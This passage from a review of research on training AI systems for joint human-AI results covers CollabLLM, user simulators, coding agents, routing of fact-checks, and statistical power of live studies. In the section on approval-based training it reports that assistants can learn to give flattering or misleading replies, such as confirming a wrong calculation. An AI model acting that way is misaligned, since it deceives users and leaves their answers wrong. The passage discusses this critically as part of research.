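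That sum is large mainly because the company is large. The 4.5% saving applies only to targeted packages. If workers switched boxes on 29.5% of these but deviated on only 5.8% of all packages, targeted packages were at most about a fifth of the total. The saving across all packages would then be less than 1% of packing time, or somewhat more if targeted packages take longer than average.

Deferring to workers makes sense in the warehouse because a box that is too large does little harm. The same approach would be a poor fit for the hospital. If an AI learned which treatments clinicians tend to miss and left them out of its recommendations, its advice would also move closer to what clinicians do, but more patients would go untreated.

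## Language-model assistants trained or routed for joint results, 2025–2026

Alibaba's packers got one instruction per parcel, and the clinicians got one score per condition. A language-model assistant, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies, works with a person over many turns. The person can ask for changes, correct the assistant or give up, so the function f from the team loss covers a whole conversation.

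Since 2025, a few groups have trained assistants to improve the result of a conversation. Others have used a model's confidence to divide questions between the model and human raters. Few researchers have tested the trained assistants live with new people, and those who did mostly measured how much people liked the assistant.

### Approval and joint results

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, an established way of tuning assistants, rewards replies that people rate highly. This objective is easy to confuse with the team loss, but the correct answer y does not appear in it:

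Approval = average over cases of rating( x, m(x) )

Training on people's feedback and training for joint results favour much the same assistant if people can recognise a good reply. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn that if people can't, their unreliable feedback may reward replies that only look good, including misleading and flattering ones. For example, a user who asks an assistant to check a wrong calculation may prefer being told that it is right, which leaves the final answer wrong.

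Approval is still a sensible measure for some tasks. A personal essay has no correct answer, so the writer's own opinion of it matters a great deal.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

An assistant that earns its reward one reply at a time has little reason to ask a question first. A reply asking which tone the user wants contains no finished text, although it may lead to a better document later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore scored each reply by the conversations that could follow from it:

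1. They prompted a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play a user with a goal, such as a particular finished article. They told it to start with vague requests and to make occasional mistakes.
2. From each candidate reply, the simulated user and the assistant continued the conversation for up to two more turns, three times over.
3. The researchers scored each continuation and took the average as the value of the reply.
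4. Training then made the replies with higher values more likely.

For a conversation t with the goal g, the score is roughly:

R(t, g) = S(final answer, y) − min(λ · length, 1) + E(t)

S compares the final answer with a reference solution y, for instance by running code against its tests. The second term penalises text that the user has to read or write, and λ sets how heavily. E is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. The first term works like the team loss. The last term is closer to approval, because a lively conversation earns credit even if the answer is wrong.

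The simulated user is a practice partner, like the cloned players in Overcooked, but nobody fitted it to recorded human behaviour.

Wu and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and compared it with the same model untrained and with an untrained model prompted to ask questions and make suggestions. The table shows the results with simulated users for the version that produced their headline figures.

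| Simulated task | Measure | Untrained | Untrained, prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 documents | Similarity to the target article (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| 600 coding problems | Code that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| 200 maths problems | Correct final answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% over the better baseline. The absolute gains are between two and four points, and the maths gain is eight more problems out of 200. The engagement score rose much further, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on documents, which is to be expected because training had rewarded engagement directly.

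### What the writers thought

For the live study, Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one of the three assistants. Each worker wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement on a topic they chose from a list. They first made notes on what they wanted to write, then spent at least eight turns with the assistant. Every three turns they rated the interaction from 1 to 10, and at the end they rated the document and the whole experience.

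With CollabLLM, 56.9% of people rated their document 9 or higher, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. This 17.6-point gap is probably the source of the "17.6%" increase in satisfaction in the paper's abstract. The share who rated the document 8 or higher barely differed (91.4% against 88.5%). People with CollabLLM finished 10.4% faster than those with the untrained model and 15.6% faster than those with the prompted model, which tended to ask unnecessary questions.

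The final ratings may come from fewer than 201 people. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 58 for CollabLLM and 61 for the untrained model, and Wu and colleagues collected 180 comments on the assistants' strengths. With groups of 58 and 61, a simple test gives p of about .055 for the gap in top document ratings. The result for engagement is a little stronger, with 63.8% finding CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the untrained model (p of about .02).

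The live results agree with the simulation in direction, since people found CollabLLM more engaging and needed less time. It is impossible to tell whether the documents improved as forecast, because the simulation measured similarity to a target article, while the live study asked writers what they thought of their own work. Nobody tested coding or maths with people, although those tasks have right answers and showed the larger relative gains in simulation. The study also had no group that wrote without an assistant, so it could not show complementarity.

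One commenter criticized the untrained model because it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", so people don't always approve of an assistant that flatters them.

### A better imitation of the user

The simulated user in CollabLLM was a language model told to act like a person. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained two copies of a small assistant with the same rewards from the same automated judges. One copy practised with a role-playing model, and the other with a model they had fine-tuned on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models.

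For the live test, 283 people on Prolific did the same kinds of writing task as in the CollabLLM study. Each saw replies from two of the three assistants side by side for at least five turns, chose the better one each time, and continued from there. The table shows the judges' scores with simulated users, out of 100, beside people's choices.

| Assistant | Score with role-played user | Score with fitted user | Live choices won against the untrained assistant |
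|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fitted user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-played user raised the score by 20 points in simulation but made no measurable difference with real people. The assistant trained with the role-played user and the one trained with a fitted simulated user looked equally good when tested with the role-played user. People preferred the one trained with the fitted user in 57.3% of direct comparisons (95% interval 53.4% to 61.1%), and the fitted simulator also ranked it higher. The agents in Yu and colleagues' grid game showed much the same pattern.

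People chose the untrained assistant over the better assistant about two times in five. On an automated test built from real conversations, the better assistant had beaten the untrained one 68.4% of the time, so its margin above 50% was less than half as large with people, although the tasks were different.

Suh and colleagues also found, using the automated test, that training with the fitted user made the assistant's answers clearer, more specific and more culturally sensitive. The assistant's numerical accuracy and the correctness of its code did not change significantly. Training of this kind seems to improve how an assistant deals with people more than its ability to solve problems.

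This result doesn't refute CollabLLM, because Suh and colleagues used a smaller model and their judges scored conversations by a rubric instead of checking answers against reference solutions. But CollabLLM's simulated gains also came from a role-played user, so its 18.5% figure is weak evidence of what people would achieve.

### Assistants for programmers

Programming would be a better test of joint results, because code either works or doesn't. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a coding agent, an assistant that can edit a program's files itself, with a reward in three parts:

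R = task success + quality of questions + respect for the user's preferences

The second part adds 0.05 if the user could easily answer every question. It deducts 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one they would have to look something up to answer. The simulated users had full descriptions of software faults but gave the agent only a vague version, so the agent had to ask for the rest. With these users, training raised the share of faults fixed from 29% to about 36%.

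Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience. They planned 100 sessions with each of three agents, so participants must have done several each. The trained agent scored 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the same model untrained and 3.79 for OpenAI's GPT-5. It solved the problem in 71% of sessions, compared with 70% for the untrained model and 85% for GPT-5. People liked the trained agent better than the untrained model, but its lead in faults fixed had shrunk from seven percentage points to one.

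The study's design may have reduced the measured gain from training. Participants could see the full description of the fault and the correct repair, so they knew far more than an ordinary user would and could steer a poor agent towards the solution. This may be why the untrained model did so much better with people than in simulation. The trained agent asked a question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents, and some participants complained of too many questions or overly general ones.

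Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, took nearly the opposite approach and trained an assistant to do less. It suggests code while a programmer types, and it should stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To find these points, the researchers had a language model estimate how predictable each piece of human-written code was, and trained the assistant on the longest continuation of i words or symbols for which:

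−log p(next i symbols | code so far) < η

Routine code is easy to predict, so the sum on the left grows slowly and the suggestion can be long. At a design decision, the sum jumps past the limit η and the suggestion ends.

When a language model played the programmer, its success rate on hard coding problems was on average 192% higher with the new assistant than with an ordinarily fine-tuned one. In a live study, 14 of 18 people (78%) preferred the new assistant to a strong baseline. The published p of .015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .03. People accepted the new assistant's suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Some of this follows from the design, because short, predictable suggestions are easier to accept. The simulated programmer solved more problems, but preference and acceptance don't show whether people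 did.

### Routing questions to human raters

Jain and colleagues worked on a task with a checkable outcome, judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Developers need such judgements to train and evaluate models, and people find them hard. An AI rater searched the web and gave a verdict on each of 1,918 sentences 50 times. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with it. The rule was:

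Use the AI's verdict if its confidence is above 0.62, otherwise use the majority vote of human raters

In the first experiment, 475 people from Prolific rated the sentences without AI help, and the analysis used about 5.5 ratings per sentence. The rule left 280 sentences, about 15% of the total.

The researchers then tested what help to give by dividing new raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work: its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict or confidence, or two opposing arguments. Only search results with quoted evidence made people significantly more accurate on the low-confidence sentences, by four to six points (the published baseline figures disagree slightly). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who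 saw only the search results and quoted evidence were 79.3% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters, and 64.0% accurate when it was wrong, compared with 61.5%.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing on a wider range of questions, including graduate-level science, long texts, factual searches and deception detection. They used GPT-5-mini as the AI and collected answers from more than 420 lay participants. They chose their thresholds on 40% of the questions and scored the results on the other 60%. The table compares the percentage of correct answers in the two studies.

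| | Fact-checking, unaided raters | Fact-checking, raters shown evidence | Mixed questions, unaided | Mixed questions, people shown the AI's two likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all items | 87.7 | 87.7 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| People alone, all items | 80.6 | – | 49.9 | – |
| AI, low-confidence items | 60.5 | 60.5 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| People, low-confidence items | 71.3 | 84.5 | 28.4 | 38.3 |
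| AI and people combined | 89.3 | 91.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

Routing achieved complementarity in fact-checking because people beat the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. On the mixed questions, unaided people did even worse than the AI when the AI was unsure, and the combined gain was 0.4 points, or only about four of 952 questions. Xu and colleagues found that the AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, so a perfect routing rule could have added almost nine points. The AI's confidence identified these items poorly, and on the deception tests it did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy mainly where the AI was already right.

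Both groups collected people's answers first and applied the routing rule afterwards, instead of routing live. Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 threshold because accuracy on the same sentences was highest around there, which probably makes the 89.3% slightly too high. The gain held over a range of thresholds, however. The later raters also saw only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower, so their answers avoid one weakness of ordinary replay.

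The gain from showing evidence is less certain. The accuracy of people's majority vote on the low-confidence sentences rose from 71.3% to 84.5%, while individual raters gained only four to six points in the side-by-side test. However, the unaided votes came from the first experiment and the aided ones from a later group of 264 people, many of whom may have had practice. In a further round, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate (p = .004). Routing still gave 90.3% accuracy, so its benefit lasted better than that of the AI's help.

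People have worked live with language models that were not trained for teamwork. For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players could mute an AI teammate to stop it answering on its own. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have with the AI left on, although 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal. The players, who knew the game well and could hear the AI's mistakes as it made them, delegated much better than the workers who passed photographs to an AI in the experiments of Fügener and colleagues.

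## Tasks, sample sizes and what the studies could detect

Live studies of people working with AI ranged in size from 12 students to 2,751 online participants. How far a result can be trusted depends on the study's size, the arms it compared and the task. The table lists the main live experiments from the earlier sections. "People" is the total number of participants across all arms, and a dash means no comparable forecast is available.

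| Year | Study | What was optimised | Task and participants | People | Decisions each | Compared with | Offline forecast | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carroll and colleagues | Game partner | Cooking game, crowd workers | 60 | 5 games | Two agents trained without human data | Much higher scores (chart) | Ahead in 3 of 5 kitchens |
| 2019 | Hilgard and colleagues | Picture | Point clouds, students | 12 | 15 per round | Nothing | – | 68% in first round, 91% by fifth |
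| 2019 | Fügener and colleagues | Hand-over rule | Photographs, crowd workers | 449 | 100 | People alone, AI alone | – | 87.0%, AI alone 77.0% |
| 2021 | Bondi and colleagues | Hand-over rule and message | Wildlife photographs, online participants | 198 | 80 | No message | No effect of message | 61.9%, without message 58.4% |
| 2022 | Vodrahalli and colleagues | Displayed confidence | Pictures, comments and census details, online participants | 300 | 32 | Original display | +1.9 points | UK +8.5 and +1.7 points, US as chart |
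| 2022 | Noti and Chen | When to advise | Pretrial risk, crowd workers | 1,096 | 50 | No advice, constant advice, other policies | – | Score 0.781, constant advice 0.770 |
| 2022 | Sun and colleagues | Packing instructions | Parcels, warehouse workers | 757 | Over 1,000 | Original algorithm | – | 4.5% less time on targeted packages |
| 2023 | Hemmer and colleagues | Classifier and hand-over rule | Distorted photographs, online participants | 196 | 20 | People alone, AI alone | – | 80.0%, AI alone 75.8% |
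| 2023 | Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez | Length of answer list | Distorted photographs, online participants | 2,751 | About 71 | Optional list | – | Strict list more accurate |
| 2024 | Mahmood and colleagues | Classifier | Dogs and objects, crowd workers | 130 | 18 | Standard model | – | 75%, standard model 68% |
| 2024 | Yu and colleagues | Game partner | Grid game, crowd workers | 400 | 30 games | Four other agents | Reward 0.77, next best 0.66, if people infer goals | Highest reward (chart) |
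| 2025 | Straitouri and colleagues | Range of allowed moves | Wildfire game, online participants | 1,600 | 10 games | People alone, AI alone | – | Reward 2.31% above AI alone |
| 2025 | Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Number of cases handed over | Patient appointments, online participants | 800 | 8 tasks | People alone, algorithm alone | – | Above both (chart) |
| 2025 | Jabbour and colleagues | Nothing (ideal rule) | Treatment decisions, clinicians | 259 | 9 patients | No AI, all predictions shown | 62% | 55% |
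| 2025 | Eisemann and colleagues | Thresholds for advice | Breast X-rays, radiologists | 119 | Thousands | Reading without the AI viewer, not randomised | 2.6 points more cancers caught | 17.6% more cancers found |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | Writing assistant | Documents, crowd workers | 201 | 1 document | Two untrained assistants | 18.5% higher scores | Top rating from 56.9%, untrained 39.3% |
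| 2025 | Sun and colleagues | Coding agent | Software faults, programmers | 33 | About 9 sessions | Untrained model, GPT-5 | 36% fixed, untrained 29% | 71% solved, untrained 70% |
| 2026 | Suh and colleagues | Writing assistant | Documents, online participants | 283 | At least 5 choices | Two other assistants | Judges' score 82.5, untrained 60.9 | Won 58.1% of choices against untrained |

Half of the studies have no comparable forecast. In five more, the forecast and the live result are on different scales, or the researchers published one of them only as a chart. A reader can calculate the difference between the two in only four rows. In two of those, the wildlife photograph and clinician studies, the "forecast" is only the usual assumption in replay evaluation that people decide as they would without AI.

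### Why people count for more than decisions

The number of decisions can make a study look larger than it is. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues collected 80,000 matching decisions, but they came from 800 people working on 40 versions of the task. One person's answers resemble each other because they depend on the same knowledge and effort. Someone who knows dogs, for example, gets most of the terriers right. Another answer from the same worker therefore adds less information about people in general than a first answer from a new one.

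The intervals on the charts published by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues come from running their tuning algorithm 100 times on the same recorded tasks, which doesn't add people to the sample. They show how much the algorithm's estimates vary from run to run, and would probably be wider if they also included the variation from recruiting a different 800 people.

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would usually find. "Usually" conventionally means four times in five, with p below .05. Suppose that each arm has n people who give k answers each, that their average accuracy is p, and that their true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of s. Then:

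Variance of one person's score = s² + (p(1 − p) − s²) / k

Standard error of the difference between arms = √(2 × variance / n)

Minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The first term of the variance is the real difference in skill between people, and the second is luck from answering only k questions. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to reach p = .05, and if the true difference is 0.84 standard errors larger than that, the study has an 80% chance of reaching it.

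### The dogs and golf balls again

Mahmood and colleagues' classifier experiment had 130 people, with 18 images each. The other inputs are assumptions: 65 people in each arm, an average accuracy of 70%, and a spread of 10 percentage points between people.

1. Differences in skill add 0.10², or 0.010, to the variance of a person's score.
2. Luck over 18 images adds (0.21 − 0.01) / 18, or about 0.011.
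3. The standard deviation of one person's score is the square root of 0.021, about 14.5 points.
4. The average of 65 such scores has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the difference between two averages has one of about 2.5.
5. The minimum detectable effect is about 7 points.

The reported gain is also that size. A 95% interval around it would run from about 2 to 12 points, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. If the true gain had been 4 points, the experiment would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

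Treating all 2,340 answers as independent gives a standard error of about 1.9 points. The result depends on the assumed spread as follows.

| Assumed spread between people | Standard error of the difference | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points (answers independent) | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 5 points | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 10 points | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| 15 points | 3.2 | 8.9 |

The main paper reports p < .001 for the seven-point gain but doesn't give the spread of people's scores. A test comparing those scores would produce a p that low only if the spread were about 5 points or less, whereas a test that treats answers as independent would produce it whatever the spread. The clustering of answers by person matters more for weaker findings, such as the four-point gain on objects, where p is about .07 if the answers are independent and about .14 if the spread is 10 points.

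Recruiting more people helps more than asking each person for more answers. Doubling the number of images per person would reduce the minimum detectable effect from 7.1 points to 6.1. Doubling the number of people instead would produce the same total number of answers but reduce it to 5.0. With 130 people, even an unlimited number of images would reduce it only to 4.9. To detect a two-point gain at 18 images each, a study would need about 830 people per arm.

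### Images and models are samples too

These calculations treat the images as fixed, but participants saw only a sample of 300. The team-trained model trailed the standard one by four points on the full test set and by six on that sample, so the choice of images alone widened the gap. If we also assume that the benefit of team training varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error rises to about 2.8 points and the minimum detectable effect to nearly 8.

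The same problem affects the clinician study. Jabbour and colleagues estimated accuracy without AI at 62%, with an interval from 47% to 75%. The interval is very wide for 259 clinicians, probably because the analysis covered only 28 predictions of unequal difficulty. Each clinician made about two of those decisions without AI and fewer than four with it. Even if every decision had been independent, the study could have reliably detected only a difference in accuracy of about nine points or more between unaided decisions and decisions with the prediction withheld, and the measured shortfall was seven points.

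In the painting task of Vodrahalli and colleagues, the adviser was right on 90% of 32 questions, so it was wrong on only about three. The evidence on what happens when it is confidently wrong therefore comes from about three paintings, regardless of the number of participants.

The trained model also depends partly on chance, because training starts from random values. Mahmood and colleagues describe one model of each kind, and another training run might have given a somewhat different pair. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) avoided relying on a single training run in its user study. Its 40 participants each played six rounds of Overcooked, each round with a different type of agent, and the researchers drew each agent at random from five training runs. But any comparison between two types of agent used at most 40 pairs of games.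 With 40 pairs, a study can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.44 standard deviations of the within-pair differences.

### Twenty-five people and a forecast of 1.9 points

The study of the adjusted confidence display had about 25 people per arm in each task, and each person answered 32 questions. Assuming a final accuracy of 75% and a standard deviation of 10 points between people, the standard error of the difference between arms is about 3.5 points. The smallest effect the study could reliably detect is therefore about 10 points, while the simulated gain was 1.9 points.

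If that forecast had been exactly right, a single task would have shown a significant difference only about one time in twelve. To be significant, the measured gain needed to be about 7 points, more than three times the forecast gain. The 8.5-point gain on British paintings has a rough interval from 1.6 to 15.4 points, which includes the simulated gain of 3.1 points for an adviser that is right 85% of the time. The live result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the forecast. Combining the four American tasks, with about 100 people per arm, lowers the minimum detectable effect to about 5 points, still well above the forecast.

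Sun and colleagues' coding agent led the untrained model by seven points in simulation and by one point with programmers. With 100 planned sessions per agent, the standard error of the lead would be over six points even if the 33 programmers had all been equally skilled. The live study was therefore too small to distinguish a seven-point lead from none, and its result is weak evidence that the gain disappeared with real users.

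Yu and colleagues' grid-game study was large enough to detect the differences predicted by its simulations. In simulations of the eight-by-eight version, the belief-based agent led the next best by 11 points if people inferred its goal, and trailed the behaviour-based agent by 6 points if they did not. With about 80 people per arm and 30 games each, the study could detect differences of about 6 points, if each game counts roughly as a success or a failure.

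### Comparing people with themselves

A study can detect smaller effects if it subtracts the differences in skill between people. Vodrahalli and colleagues recorded every participant's first answer before showing the advice, so they could measure how much each person's accuracy changed. Suppose advice turns 10% of answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, roughly in line with their earlier data, and this improvement varies between people by 5 points. The standard error for 25 people per arm then falls from 3.5 points to about 2.3. The minimum detectable effect is still about 6.5 points, more than three times the forecast.

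The method assumes that the study arm doesn't affect the first answer. But in Noti and Chen's study, participants made different first estimates when they always got advice. Measuring only the change after advice would have missed that effect.

Another option is to put every participant in every arm. Bondi and colleagues showed each person 20 photographs with each of the four messages. If a message affects everyone equally, 198 people are enough to detect a difference of about 3 points between two messages. With the same people divided into four separate groups, the smallest detectable difference would be more than 6 points. But when everyone sees every arm, one arm can influence another, for example if people relax on photographs that carry no deferral message.

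In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), participants played 20 short games of Overcooked, some alone and the rest with four AI agents in random order. Eight of them also played with an expert human, always after the agents, so practice may have raised their scores with the human. The researchers compared the expert with the agents using a test that did not account for the same people playing with both. With only eight people on one side, such a test can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so an agent may be far from matching a human expert even if the test finds no significant difference.

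### Tasks with room for a team to win

Thirteen of the 18 studies in the table recruited online workers, usually for a single session. Six of those 13 used image or short-text classification tasks, which are cheap to run and have known answers. A single session shows how people first react to a new system, but not what they do after learning how it behaves. Only the warehouse and breast-screening studies followed people at work for longer than a session.

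Online samples also contain people who aren't trying. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues removed 56 of 856 participants for failing attention checks, and Jabbour and colleagues excluded 13 survey responses that were suspiciously quick and came in at odd hours.

Several design choices also gave teams more room to beat their AI. Mahmood and colleagues stopped training early, Bondi and colleagues picked photographs on which the AI was right exactly half the time, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues withheld information from their algorithm.

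The effect of task choice is clearest in the 2021 study of explanations by Bansal and colleagues. In the earlier studies they reviewed, no team beat its AI. They instead used book reviews, beer reviews and law-school admission questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Teams did better than either people or the AI alone in every condition, including the one that showed only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The change of task was enough to produce this result without training the AI for team performance.

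Simple arithmetic explains why:

Largest possible gain over the AI alone = share of cases the AI gets wrong × share of those that people get right

If the AI is wrong on 27% of cases and people are right on half of those, a perfect team could be 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. The maximum gain falls to 2.5 points if the AI is wrong on only 5% of cases and people are right on the same share of them. People may also be able to correct a smaller share of a better model's errors, because the remaining cases tend to be hard for everyone.

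Holding a model back is a reasonable way to test whether people respond to team training as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that the method would help with the best model available. On Xu and colleagues' mixed questions, GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate than lay people, who were right on only 29% of the questions it got wrong. At that rate, a perfect team could gain at most 1.4 points over an AI that was right on 95% of questions. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, however, lay people were still more accurate than the AI on sentences where the AI's confidence was low.

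The results from crowd workers and weakened classifiers therefore apply best to work in which people are still about as accurate as the AI, or know things it doesn't. A ward doctor who has examined the patient may have such knowledge, but a crowd worker looking at the same photograph as the classifier usually doesn't. A gain measured with a classifier that is right 65% of the time is also weak evidence of a similar gain with one that is right 95% of the time.

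### Comparisons to look for

A reader who wants to know whether training for the team helped should look for five comparisons:

- A standard model, used by the same kind of people through the same interface. Without this arm, an improvement may come from practice or from having any AI at all.
- People alone, recruited at the same time and given the same cases. Fügener and colleagues saw accuracy fall by about 20 points between their 2018 and 2021 participants, so a figure borrowed from an earlier group can be badly wrong.
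- The AI alone, on the cases that participants actually saw. If the researchers held the model back, they should also give the accuracy of the fully trained version.
- A simple confidence rule, such as letting the AI decide whenever its confidence passes a threshold, or just showing its confidence. In the study of explanations, showing the AI's confidence worked about as well as adding explanations. For Vodrahalli and colleagues, constant high confidence worked as well as the optimised display.
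- A forecast published before the live study, in the same units as the live result and with the minimum detectable effect beside it. Researchers should also check the simulated people behind it against real ones. The behaviour model of Yu and colleagues predicted 79% of new workers' moves in the experiment they built it from, but 73% when people played with the new agents.

Measuring the AI's accuracy alone requires no extra participants, and researchers can estimate a threshold rule from the people-alone answers, though that estimate has the usual weakness of replay. The team-trained system, the standard model and people alone each need a live arm. Dividing 130 people among three arms would raise the minimum detectable effect in the classifier experiment from about 7 points to almost 9, and keeping it at 7 would take 195 people.
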